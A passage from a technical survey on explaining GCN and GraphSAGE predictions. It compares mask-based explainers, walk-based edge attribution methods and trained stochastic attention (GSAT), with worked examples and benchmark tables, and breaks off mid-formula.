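The derivation treats each mask value as the probability that an edge belongs to the explanation, then replaces the average over random subgraphs with a single averaged graph. This replacement is justified only if the objective is convex, which it is not for a neural network. Ying and colleagues rely instead on their finding that the method often gives good explanations in practice.

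GNNExplainer also applies the same mask value to an edge in every layer, so it cannot keep a's message to t in layer one and drop it in layer two.

### Where the masks enter GCN and GraphSAGE

In a GCN, the mask can multiply the messages and leave the degrees alone:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} m_ij/√(d_i d_j) · W h_j )

Here m_ii = 1, so the mask never blocks the node's own vector. Alternatively, the mask can change the adjacency matrix before the model normalises it. Each degree d_i then becomes 1 + Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} m_ij, so the coefficients also depend on the mask. Ying and colleagues apply the mask to the adjacency matrix but do not specify whether the model recomputes the degrees, so that depends on the implementation.

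Whether the degrees are recomputed can determine whether an explanation is sufficient. The two-layer linear GCN from the previous section gave t an output of 1.55. If the explainer keeps only edge a–t, the output is 1.11 with the original degrees and 2.5 with recomputed ones. If the model predicts a class whenever the output exceeds 1.2, this edge is sufficient only with recomputed degrees.

Mean GraphSAGE offers a similar choice. With the original neighbour count, the layer becomes

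h_i′ = σ( W_1 h_i + W_2 · (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} m_ij h_j )

The node's own term has no mask, so the explainer does not need the self-loop weight that GATT lacked. Dividing by Σ m_ij instead of |N(i)| would let the explainer reduce the size penalty without dropping any information, because halving every mask value leaves the mean unchanged. For a node with a single neighbour, any positive mask value gives the same mean.

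### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start again for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network to produce the masks for many predictions. For target node v, it gives each edge a score

ω_ij = MLP( concat(z_i, z_j, z_v) )

where z_i is node i's vector after the last layer of the frozen model and MLP is an ordinary small neural network. Unlike a raw attention weight, this score depends on which node's prediction the user wants to explain.

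During training, PGExplainer turns the scores into random mask values:

m_ij = sigmoid( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ )

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ε is a random number from the same range. At a low temperature τ, most values are close to 0 or 1. A score of 2, for example, gives a value close to 1 about 88 per cent of the time. The formula is smooth, so gradients can still pass through it.

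PGExplainer's masks enter the layer equations in the same place as GNNExplainer's, and the treatment of degrees again depends on the implementation. The main term of GNNExplainer's objective rewards any increase in the predicted class's probability, whereas PGExplainer's rewards staying close to the original probabilities. If the model gave a class a probability of 60 per cent, GNNExplainer's term would favour a subgraph that raises it to 99 per cent, even if this means leaving out evidence against the class, while PGExplainer's would favour one that keeps it near 60 per cent. PGExplainer's objective also includes size and entropy penalties.

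### GraphMask

GraphMask comes closer to an attention layer, because it computes a separate gate for every message in every layer. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, train a small network to compute each gate z_ij from the message and the vectors of the two nodes. When a gate closes, a learned baseline message r takes the place of the original:

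new message = z_ij · message + (1 − z_ij) · r

Each layer has its own r. For models in matrix form, Schlichtkrull and colleagues apply the gates to the already normalised adjacency matrix. In a GCN this gives

h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} 1/√(d_i d_j) · [ z_ij · W h_j + (1 − z_ij) · r ] )

The degrees therefore don't change. The equivalent for mean GraphSAGE replaces each h_j in the average with z_ij h_j + (1 − z_ij) r and still divides by |N(i)|. With max-pooling, GraphMask could learn a baseline low enough never to be the maximum, which prevents a masked message from exceeding negative ones, as it can when it is set to zero.

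Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose a baseline because a model trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of those neighbours are removed. Some edges may matter only because they keep the normalisation right. The baseline lets GraphMask remove the information such an edge carries without removing the edge itself.

Closed gates have to be exactly zero, because even a message scaled by 0.01 can pass on information that a later layer amplifies. GraphMask achieves this with the "hard concrete" distribution. It draws a value s with the same kind of formula as PGExplainer, stretches it beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clips the result:

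z = min( 1, max( 0, l + s · (r_max − l) ) )

Here l is below 0 and r_max is above 1. For example, if l = −0.2 and r_max = 1.2, then s = 0.1 gives −0.06, which becomes 0, and s = 0.9 gives 1.06, which becomes 1. GraphMask's attribution score is the probability that a gate is not zero.

Training minimises the expected number of non-zero gates over a dataset while keeping the difference between the original and gated outputs within a tolerance (0.03 in the experiments). All gates start open, and training adds them one layer at a time, starting with the top layer.

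The baseline r could hide a real dependence. If nearly all neighbours send similar messages, training can bring r close to them, and the gates can close without changing the prediction. The closed gates would show that those messages were not unusual, but the prediction might still depend on receiving a message of that kind.

### How gates differ from attention weights

A GraphMask gate, like a GAT attention weight, is a number for one message in one layer, computed from the node vectors by a function shared by all edges. But GAT uses its attention weights to make the prediction, while the frozen GCN made its original prediction without the gates, which is equivalent to leaving every gate open. A closed gate means that the prediction would hold if the message were replaced, but the model may still have used that message in its original prediction.

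The attention weights on edges entering a node must also add up to one, so one can increase only if others decrease, whereas gates can all be open or all closed. Gates are trained to preserve an existing model's output with few messages, while attention weights are trained to help GAT predict the right labels.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues showed the difference between sufficient and used edges with a simple counting task. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the model had to decide whether one given colour was more common than another. A one-layer R-GCN, a variant of GCN with a separate weight matrix for each edge type, solved the task perfectly. The model had to count all edges of both colours, so the correct explanation was known to be those edges. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong in that explanation, and recall is the share of the explanation's edges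 that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, gates optimised for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, one shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

If the answer was "more black than blue", GNNExplainer could keep one black edge and no blue ones. This preserves the prediction but misrepresents how the model reached it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the problem "hindsight bias". A shared gate network helps because it uses only information available when the model computes the message, and because it gives two messages with identical inputs the same gate probability. PGExplainer also shares its network across predictions, but that network takes the target's final vector as input,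 so it may be more exposed to this bias.

The shared version of GraphMask also explained a question-answering model with three R-GCN layers better than GNNExplainer did. It kept 27 per cent of the edges, most of them in the bottom layer, while changing accuracy by only 0.4 per cent. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer 4.3 per cent of its total score, yet dropping that layer reduced accuracy by 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the top layer.

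GraphMask did less well in Shin and colleagues' tests on GAT, where it scored well below both GATT and GNNExplainer. The counting task is also unusually favourable to a shared network, because the same simple rule identifies the relevant edges in every graph.

A weight is not necessarily a good importance score just because the model used it in its computation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined a language model component that learned a gate for every message during ordinary training. Removing the messages with unusually low gate values, 42 per cent of the total, reduced its F1 score by 16.1 per cent. With GraphMask, the best version of the model kept 4 per cent of its messages, and its F1 score fell by 0.62 per cent. The original gates seem to have scaled messages rather than selected the important ones.

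### Results on GCN

Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer was on average 17.1 per cent more accurate at recovering planted explanations than the alternatives, including averaged attention weights. But those weights came from a separately trained GAT, so the comparison was partly between models.

The early tests of PGExplainer used a network specially designed for the GNNExplainer experiments. In an extended version of the work, Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, repeated them with a standard GCN. These are the AUROCs for finding the planted edges:

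| Dataset | GNNExplainer, special network | PGExplainer, special network | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

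BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, and the tree datasets attach cycles or grids to a binary tree. The task in BA-2motifs and MUTAG is to classify whole graphs. PGExplainer did better than GNNExplainer on five of the six datasets with GCN, and once trained, it was 6 to 103 times faster.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the GCN's weaker predictions. That could explain the result on BA-Community, where the GCN's test accuracy was 71 per cent. It doesn't explain BA-Shapes, where the GCN classified every test node correctly and GNNExplainer's AUROC still fell to 0.742. On BA-2motifs, the GCN was 95 per cent accurate, yet both explainers scored close to chance. Either the explainers failed to find what the GCN used, or the GCN used something other than the planted pattern.

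These datasets are a poor guide to GraphSAGE. In four of the six, every node has the same features, a vector of ones. A GCN can distinguish the nodes through its degree-based coefficients, so how masking treats degrees may matter a lot here. GraphSAGE with mean or max-pooling computes the same result at every node, because the number of identical neighbours doesn't affect their mean or maximum. It could not learn BA-Shapes or the tree datasets without additional features.

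*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared explainers that mask or delete parts of a graph, with GCN as the default model. One of them, Lucic and colleagues' CF-GNNExplainer, changed the predicted class for about 63 per cent of the nodes tested on BA-Shapes, 91 per cent on Tree-Grid and half on Tree-Cycles, typically by deleting one or two edges. On BA-Shapes, 91.5 per cent of the deleted edges belonged to the planted house-shaped motif. A changed prediction is direct evidence that the deletions mattered, although some of the effect may come from the resulting change in node degrees.

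### Different runs give different masks

Kosan and colleagues also ran each explainer three times on the same GCN with different random seeds. They took the ten highest-scoring edges from each run and measured the overlap between two runs as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They then compared explanations of the GCN with those of a GraphSAGE trained on the same data. The table gives the overlap between the first two GCN runs, then the overlap between GCN and GraphSAGE. RCExplainer is another method that trains one network for many graphs.

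| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.46 |
| Proteins | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| Mutag | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.54 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.26 |
| AIDS | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.81 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.37 | 0.71 / 0.52 |

Switching from GCN to GraphSAGE changed GNNExplainer's explanation barely more than rerunning it on the same GCN, so its results can't show whether the two architectures rely on different edges. RCExplainer gives better evidence of a difference because its explanations were stable between runs but overlapped much less after the switch. However, the GraphSAGE model was also newly trained, and without a second GCN trained from scratch, we can't tell how much of the drop in overlap comes from the architecture.

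The high figures on AIDS are partly due to the small size of its molecules. They average about 16 edges, so two random choices of ten edges from such a molecule would share about six. On IMDB-B, where the graphs average almost 100 edges, GNNExplainer's two runs typically shared only about three of their ten.

One reply is that several different explanations can be equally good. Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the prediction about equally well across runs, even when they contained different edges. When they removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained the model, it often performed about as well as before. The retraining result shows that the data contain redundant evidence, but not which evidence the original GCN used.

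Redundancy helps explain why masks vary between runs, but a single mask is still uninformative about redundant edges. If the evidence from either of two neighbours is enough, an explainer that keeps one of them at random makes the other look unimportant. Running the explainer several times and reporting how often each edge appears would at least reveal the problem. GraphMask was fairly consistent on the question-answering model, where its gate decisions over five seeds had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

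### Can the explainer exploit the mask?

Masked graphs may look unlike anything in the training data. This is a problem for any deletion test, but it is worse for a mask explainer, because the explainer searches for masks that produce the desired output. It may find a set of edges that produces the right class only because the model behaves oddly on such a sparse graph. In the four-node GCN, for example, keeping a single edge and recomputing the degrees raises the output from 1.55 on the full graph to 2.5.

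Soft masks can also add information that the model did not get from the graph. Suppose all nodes have the same features and a mean GraphSAGE cannot distinguish them. If an explainer halves every message to one node but still divides by the original number of neighbours, the average is also halved. The prediction for that node may then change, even though the unmasked model could not use the graph to tell it from any other node.

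GraphMask best addresses both objections. In this example, its baseline can equal the common message, so closing a gate has no effect. Its exact zeros also prevent small mask values from leaking information. But a node that receives many baseline messages may be unlike any node in the training data. PGExplainer is trained to match the original probabilities, which discourages subgraphs that make the model much more confident, but an unusual graph could still produce matching output.

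GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also optimise over a graph with fractional edges, but thresholding then gives the user a subgraph with whole ones. An edge weight of 0.4 might preserve the prediction when neither 0 nor 1 would. A fair test should therefore run the model on the final subgraph and treat node degrees as a user would assume.

### Explaining a simpler copy of the model

Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the GCN or GraphSAGE, then explain the simpler model instead. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) does this with a linear graph model. Its faster version, FastDnX, ran at least 200 times faster than the competing methods on real-world tasks.

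In Shin and colleagues' comparison, FastDnX did best on BA-Shapes but poorly on Infection. The BA-Shapes result may be partly due to the dataset. *Distill n' Explain* reports that node degree largely separates planted patterns from the rest of the graph in datasets of this type. A method could therefore find the planted houses in BA-Shapes without learning much about the model it is supposed to explain.

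One could also distill a GCN or GraphSAGE into a GAT, then use GATT to combine the GAT's attention weights. But training the GAT to match the original model's outputs would not force it to use the same edges. If two neighbours carry the same evidence, the GCN might use both while the GAT attends to only one. The attention weights could then be misleading about the GCN, even if they explained the GAT faithfully and the two models agreed on every prediction.

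## Can each edge's contribution be computed from the forward pass?

The forward pass of a trained GCN or GraphSAGE with mean aggregation produces everything needed to calculate each edge's contribution to the prediction. The calculation adds up scores for walks through the graph, as GATT does with attention weights, but each score also includes the features passed along the walk and the weight matrices applied to them. The result is exact in a linear model, but with nonlinear layers it depends on conventions that differ between published methods.

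### The size of a message

GATT gives b's message to t a positive score even though the message is a zero vector. Researchers studying transformers, the networks behind modern language models, had a similar problem. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention layer as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the input vector x_j after a learned linear transformation. They proposed measuring ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, the length of the vector that j adds to the sum, instead of α_ij alone.

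This made a large difference in BERT, an early transformer. BERT gives very high attention weights to a marker separating two passages of text, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel out. When they used attention in a German–English translation model to match words with their translations, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 per cent with the weights and 25.0 per cent with the lengths.

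The same correction works when the weight is constant. In a GCN, the message from j to i has length ‖W h_j‖/√(d_i d_j). In the first layer of the four-node example, with W = 1, a's message to t has length 4/3 and b's has length 0, even though b has the larger coefficient. In mean GraphSAGE, a neighbour adds a vector of length ‖W_2 h_j‖/|N(i)| and the node itself adds one of length ‖W_1 h_i‖, so there is no need to invent a self-loop weight.

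But a message's length doesn't indicate which class it supports. In the earlier example of a paper that cites one paper containing "gene" and another containing "robot", both messages have length 1/2, although one supports biology and the other robotics. Explaining a prediction requires each message's signed contribution to one class's score, traced through all the layers.

### Adding up the walks

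In a two-layer GCN without biases, the walk c→a→t contributes this much to the score of class y:

1/√(d_t d_a) · 1/√(d_a d_c) · [ W(2) P_a W(1) x_c ]_y

Here x_c is c's feature vector, and P_a is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in a's layer-one vector and a 0 for each unit that ReLU sets to zero. The sum of these products over all walks that end at t is exactly the model's score for y.

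The calculation is simplest for the linear GCN from the earlier deletion example, where every weight is 1 and t's output is 1.55:

| Walk | Product of coefficients | Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| t→t→t | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 |
| a→t→t | 0.111 | 4 | 0.444 |
| b→t→t | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |
| a→a→t | 0.111 | 4 | 0.444 |
| t→a→t | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 |
| c→a→t | 0.136 | 2 | 0.272 |
| b→b→t | 0.204 | 0 | 0 |
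| t→b→t | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |

The last column adds up to 1.55. The walks that use the message from a to t contribute 1.272, and those that use the message from b to t contribute 0.167. GATT with fixed coefficients ranked b's message first, so including the features reverses the order.

The method also distinguishes between neighbours in mean GraphSAGE, where the fixed coefficients are the same for all of a node's neighbours. Each step from a node to itself uses W_1, and each step from a neighbour uses W_2 divided by the number of neighbours. If all the weights are 1 and there is no nonlinearity or rescaling, t's output is 6.25. Walks through a's message to t contribute 4.75, and walks through b's message to t contribute 0.5.

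Edge scores can be computed without listing the walks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) places a multiplier of 1 on every message in every layer and takes the gradient of the output with respect to each multiplier. In a model without biases, this gradient equals the total contribution of all walks that use the message in that layer. A single backward pass, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, gives the gradients for all the multipliers.

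He and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the gradient also equals the fall in the output when the message is set to zero in that layer. To get the effect of removing an edge from every layer, we have to count each walk only once. In the GCN example, the gradients for edge a–t add up to 1.383, but this counts the walk t→a→t twice because it uses the edge in both layers. Counting it once gives 1.272, which equals the fall from 1.55 to 0.278 in the earlier deletion test with degrees fixed. The results for the other two edges also match that test.

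### GNN-LRP: the relevance of a walk

Scores for individual edges can hide their combined effect. If both a–c and a–t score highly, we can't tell whether c's feature mattered or a's own feature did. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) therefore score whole walks in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*.

Their simpler method, GNN-GI, multiplies gradients by inputs layer by layer, which gives the same walk products as above. If the network has biases, these products no longer add up to the output. Gradients can also be very noisy in deep networks. Their main method, GNN-LRP, tries to reduce both problems with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes it backwards as "relevance". For a GCN, the rule is

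R_jKL = Σ_{k ∈ K} [ λ_JK h_j w*_jk / Σ_{J′} Σ_{j′ ∈ J′} λ_J′K h_j′ w*_j′k ] · R_kL

Capital letters stand for nodes in successive layers of the walk, and lowercase letters for single units within those nodes. λ_JK is the coefficient on the message from J to K, h_j is the value of unit j, and R_kL is the relevance that has reached unit k along the later part of the walk. The fraction is the share of k's input that came from j, so j receives the same share of k's relevance.

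*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the adjusted weight w* as w + γ · max(0, w). If γ is zero, the rule gives the plain walk products. A larger γ gives positive weights more of the relevance, which makes the scores less noisy but also dependent on a number the user chooses.

Schnake and colleagues list mean GraphSAGE among the models that GNN-LRP covers. The method's main drawback is that a full explanation needs a forward and a backward pass for every walk. The four-node graph has eight walks to t with two layers and 21 with three. If every node had ten neighbours, there would be 1,331 walks to t with three layers and 161,051 with five.

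Faster methods look only for the most relevant walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives polynomial-time methods for finding them. The search is exact for walks between single units and approximate for walks between nodes, where it averages over the units in each node. He and colleagues instead keep the full matrices until the last layer. On a version of Infection with a four-layer network, their search recovered 99.1 per cent of the planted paths, compared with 91.1 per cent for the averaging method, in about the same time.

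### GOAt: dividing each product into equal shares

A walk that contains several edges counts in full towards each of them. In the linear GCN, the effects of removing a–t, a–c and t–b add up to 1.711, more than the output of 1.55, because a–t and a–c both get full credit for c→a→t. GOAt, the method of Lu and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the credit.

GOAt expands the output into a sum of products and splits each product equally among its variables. In an example from Lu and colleagues, one entry of the output is

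y = 10·A_11·A_12·A_23 + 8·A_11·A_13·A_33 + 11·A_12·A_21·A_13

Each A is 1 if its edge is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any edge in a product makes that product zero, so Lu and colleagues treat all the edges in it as equally essential. A_11 appears in the first two products and gets a third of each, or 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. All the shares add up to 29, the value of y.

A share of 6 doesn't mean that removing the edge would lower y by 6. Removing A_11 would eliminate both products and lower y by 18. Equal sharing can also change the ranking of edges, even in a linear model. The table applies it to the four-node GCN, treating the coefficients as the variables and the features as constants:

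| Edge | Fall in output when set to zero | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| a–t | 1.272 | 0.692 |
| a–c | 0.272 | 0.136 |
| t–b | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Self-loops | – | 0.556 |

Edge a–c has a larger effect than t–b but gets a smaller share, because it splits the credit for c→a→t with a–t. Both columns are correct, but the first is more useful for predicting what happens when an edge is removed, and the second for dividing up the output without counting anything twice.

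For a GCN, Lu and colleagues expand the layers in matrix form. With two layers and no classifier after them, this gives

V² X W(1) W(2) + V B(1) W(2) + B(2)

where V is the matrix of fixed coefficients, X holds the features and the B terms are biases. The middle term shows that edges also carry biases from one node to another. ReLU enters through the activation patterns (each unit's output divided by its input), which GOAt multiplies into the products wherever a nonlinearity occurs.

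GraphSAGE has more terms because each layer offers a choice between the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. With two layers, and leaving out the biases, the expansion is

X W_1(1) W_1(2) + A X W_2(1) W_1(2) + A X W_1(1) W_2(2) + A² X W_2(1) W_2(2)

W_1 is again the matrix for the node itself, W_2 is the matrix for its neighbours, and the number in brackets is the layer. Three layers give eight such terms. Lu and colleagues write the layer with the plain adjacency matrix A, so for mean aggregation we would divide each row of A by the node's number of neighbours. Their derivation doesn't cover max-pooling, the LSTM aggregator or the rescaling of vectors to length one.

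GOAt treats the activation patterns as variables, so they get shares too. In a GCN with three message-passing layers and a two-layer classifier, the main products contain eight variables: three coefficients, one feature and four activation patterns. GOAt therefore first assigns half of each product to the activation patterns, then divides each pattern's share equally among the edges and features that could have influenced it. This equal division is a rough approximation. In the example, edge t–b would get as much credit as edge a–t for activating t's layer-one units, even though b's message to t carries nothing.

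Biases need a further correction because they can activate some units even without input. GOAt calculates the output with all features and coefficients set to zero, finds the shares that edges would get from the units active in that case, and subtracts them.

He et al. show that GOAt is close to the walk methods. Each product in GOAt corresponds to a walk between single units and has the same score as that walk in GNN-GI. Before the corrections for biases and activation patterns, GOAt is GNN-GI with each walk's score divided among the walk's distinct variables.

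### DEGREE and FlowX

*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tracks the contribution of a chosen group of nodes through the forward pass. It splits every vector into a "target" part from the group and a "background" part from everything else. Graph convolution is linear, so each part passes through separately. The method divides each bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, the target part becomes ReLU(target), and the background gets the rest of the output. Feng and colleagues also point out that GCN's coefficients can replace GAT's attention weights in the layer equation, which lets them use almost the same method for both models.

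*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to score walks ("message flows" in the paper). A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to a team over all the orders in which the players could join. FlowX can't remove a walk on its own, because other walks use the same messages. It therefore removes messages one at a time in random order and divides each change in the output equally among the walks that disappear. A later training step adjusts the scores to find either the edges necessary for the prediction or those sufficient for it. FlowX needs many extra runs of the model, so it does not compute the contributions from a single forward pass.

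Gui and colleagues criticise GNN-LRP for relying on gradients multiplied by inputs, which they say fails the parameter randomisation test. Walk products do depend on the trained weights, unlike fixed coefficients, but how much they change when a large network's weights are randomised has to be measured. A walk with very large features could still score highly after randomisation.

### How exact are the contributions?

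The methods can disagree even on a single ReLU unit. Suppose the unit receives 3 from a and −1 from b, with no bias, so its output is 2. The GNN-LRP row is for the case where the senders' values are positive and the negative sign comes from a weight. In the GOAt row, the only variables are the two edges and the activation pattern.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk products (GNN-GI) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
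| GNN-LRP with γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| GOAt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DEGREE, with each sender as the target in turn | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values, as in FlowX before training | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Setting the message to zero | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Without a's message, the unit would receive −1 and output 0, so its output would fall by only 2, although a sent 3. The walk products correctly describe what passed through the unit in this run, but not what would have happened without one of the messages, because removing a message can switch units on or off.

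In their theory, He and colleagues handle this by treating the ReLU units as randomly active, as Xu and colleagues do in their random-walk theorem. The network then behaves like a linear one on average, but this is again weak evidence about a single prediction. Their experiments are more reassuring, because in a four-layer ReLU network trained on Infection, the gradient for a message in one layer was usually very similar to the effect of removing it from that layer.

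Max-pooling needs a convention for dividing its output among neighbours too. The obvious one assigns each coordinate's whole value to the neighbour that supplied it, even if another neighbour sent a value almost as large. GraphSAGE's rescaling of vectors to length one raises a similar problem, because each message affects the length before rescaling. An explainer can treat that length as a constant, which keeps the contributions additive but ignores that effect.

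The contributions also depend on keeping the node degrees fixed. In the GCN example, the walks through t–b contribute positively, yet the output rises if we delete the edge and recompute the degrees. GNN-LRP and GOAt treat the coefficients as fixed, so neither would reveal this effect.

A method called KEC does take it into account. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, prove that a GCN with more than one layer is locally linear in its features but not in its edges, so no single number per edge can fully describe how the output responds to changes in the graph. KEC instead fits a simpler model

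p(X, A) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} N(A^k) X w_k

where M is the number of layers, A^k counts the routes of k steps between nodes, N normalises the result and the vectors w_k are learned. KEC changes the graph at random a few hundred times, chooses the w_k that best predict the changes in the GCN's output, and uses the gradients of the fitted model as edge scores. It is therefore an approximation fitted to the model's behaviour, not a decomposition of the forward pass.

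### Results on GCN and GraphSAGE

Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by adding or removing nodes in the order that each explanation suggested. In the activation test, they added the most relevant nodes first, so a high average output is good. In the pruning test, they removed the nodes that seemed to matter least, so a small average change is good. These are the results for two GCNs, one trained to tell apart two types of artificial graph and the other to classify the sentiment of sentences:

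| Method | Artificial, activation | Artificial, pruning | Sentiment, activation | Sentiment, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 2.72 | 1.93 | 20.05 | 20.12 |
| GNN-GI | 1.86 | 2.20 | 19.95 | 20.72 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.65 | 2.10 | 20.23 | 20.37 |
| Random | 0.75 | 3.39 | 15.27 | 22.89 |

GNN-LRP came first in three of the four tests, but GNNExplainer was close behind and won the fourth. GNN-GI, which uses the plain walk products, did much worse than both on the first test. Evidently, a decomposition that adds up neatly does not always best identify which nodes to add or remove.

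Wang and colleagues used average squared error, where lower is better, to measure how well each explanation predicts the effect of random changes to the edges of a GCN. In the first and third columns of the table, they changed each edge's weight by up to 0.5, and in the other two they dropped each edge with probability 0.5.

| Method | Cora, weights changed | Cora, edges dropped | BA-Shapes, weights changed | BA-Shapes, edges dropped |
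|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEC | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0007 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.57 |
| Best linear fit | 0.0023 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| GNNExplainer | 3.81 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| PGExplainer | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The plain gradient, which takes almost no computation, did nearly as well as KEC on Cora when the weights changed. It was about six times worse when whole edges disappeared, as we would expect if large changes switch many units on or off. KEC has an advantage because it minimises the same kind of error that the test measures. The test also puts GNNExplainer at a disadvantage, because GNNExplainer is designed to find a sufficient subgraph, not to predict the effects of random changes.

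He and colleagues offer another reason why masks lose information that gradients keep. They trained a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. The edge gradients correctly gave the two colours opposite signs. GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the prediction but gave opposing edges a score of zero, the same as irrelevant edges. Its masks were almost identical to those produced by a simple rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction).

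Lu and colleagues measured fidelity, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the edges in the explanation. On GCN, GOAt had higher fidelity than all the other methods they tested, whatever share of the edges they removed. The comparison included GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and DEGREE, but not GNN-LRP. They report these results as curves rather than numbers, so the size of GOAt's lead is hard to compare with other work.

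GOAt may also help explain why GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored close to chance on BA-2motifs with a GCN that was 95 per cent accurate. Lu and colleagues trained a GCN that classified every graph correctly, and GOAt's explanations suggested that it detected the planted house in one class and assigned the remaining graphs to the other. If so, a faithful explanation for the second class need not match its planted pattern. However, the two GCNs were trained separately and may work differently.

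There is much less evidence for GraphSAGE. Of these methods, only GOAt was introduced with a test on GraphSAGE, which used three whole-graph classification datasets: BA-2motifs, Mutagenicity and NCI1. The models' accuracies were 100, 80 and 80 per cent respectively, and the fidelity results are again plotted as curves. The test doesn't cover node classification, the original purpose of GraphSAGE, although in principle the same calculation applies there.

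### Is this still an attention-based explanation?

Feng and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they applied DEGREE to both GCN and GAT. The table gives the AUROC for finding planted patterns, along with the result for averaging GAT's attention weights:

| Dataset | DEGREE on GCN | DEGREE on GAT | Average attention in GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.739 |
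| Tree-Cycles | 0.958 | 0.919 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.667 |
| MUTAG | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.763 |

DEGREE worked about as well on models without attention as on models with it, and much better than the attention weights alone. These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the attention baseline is the simple average that GATT was designed to improve on. Even so, they don't suggest that a model needs attention for its edges to be explainable.

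These methods are post hoc edge attributions, and calling them attention-based would be misleading. An explainer calculates the contribution scores from the features, coefficients, weight matrices and active units after the GCN has made its original prediction, so the scores, like learned masks, play no part in that prediction. Like GATT, the methods follow weights along walks. They can also be applied to GAT, where the attention weights would be one factor in each product.

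## What if attention is added to the model during training?

Someone still choosing a model can extend GCN or GraphSAGE with a module that computes edge weights and train the two together. The best-known such method, GSAT, finds planted explanations much better than post hoc masks do. But this training produces a new model, so the weights don't explain a GCN or GraphSAGE that is already in use. The weights can also be misleading about the new model.

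### GSAT: making unimportant edges random

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) for classifying whole graphs. GSAT first runs the backbone on the full graph, which gives every node i a vector h_i. A small neural network then turns the vectors at the two ends of each edge into a probability:

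p_ij = sigmoid( MLP( concat(h_i, h_j) ) )

In every training pass, GSAT draws a random weight α_ij for each edge; the weight is 1 with probability p_ij and 0 otherwise. (In practice it uses a smooth approximation like PGExplainer's.) The same backbone then runs again on the graph with adjacency matrix α ⊙ A, and a final layer predicts the label from its output.

Training minimises

−log P( correct label | α ⊙ A, X ) + β Σ [ p_ij log(p_ij / r) + (1 − p_ij) log((1 − p_ij) / (1 − r)) ]

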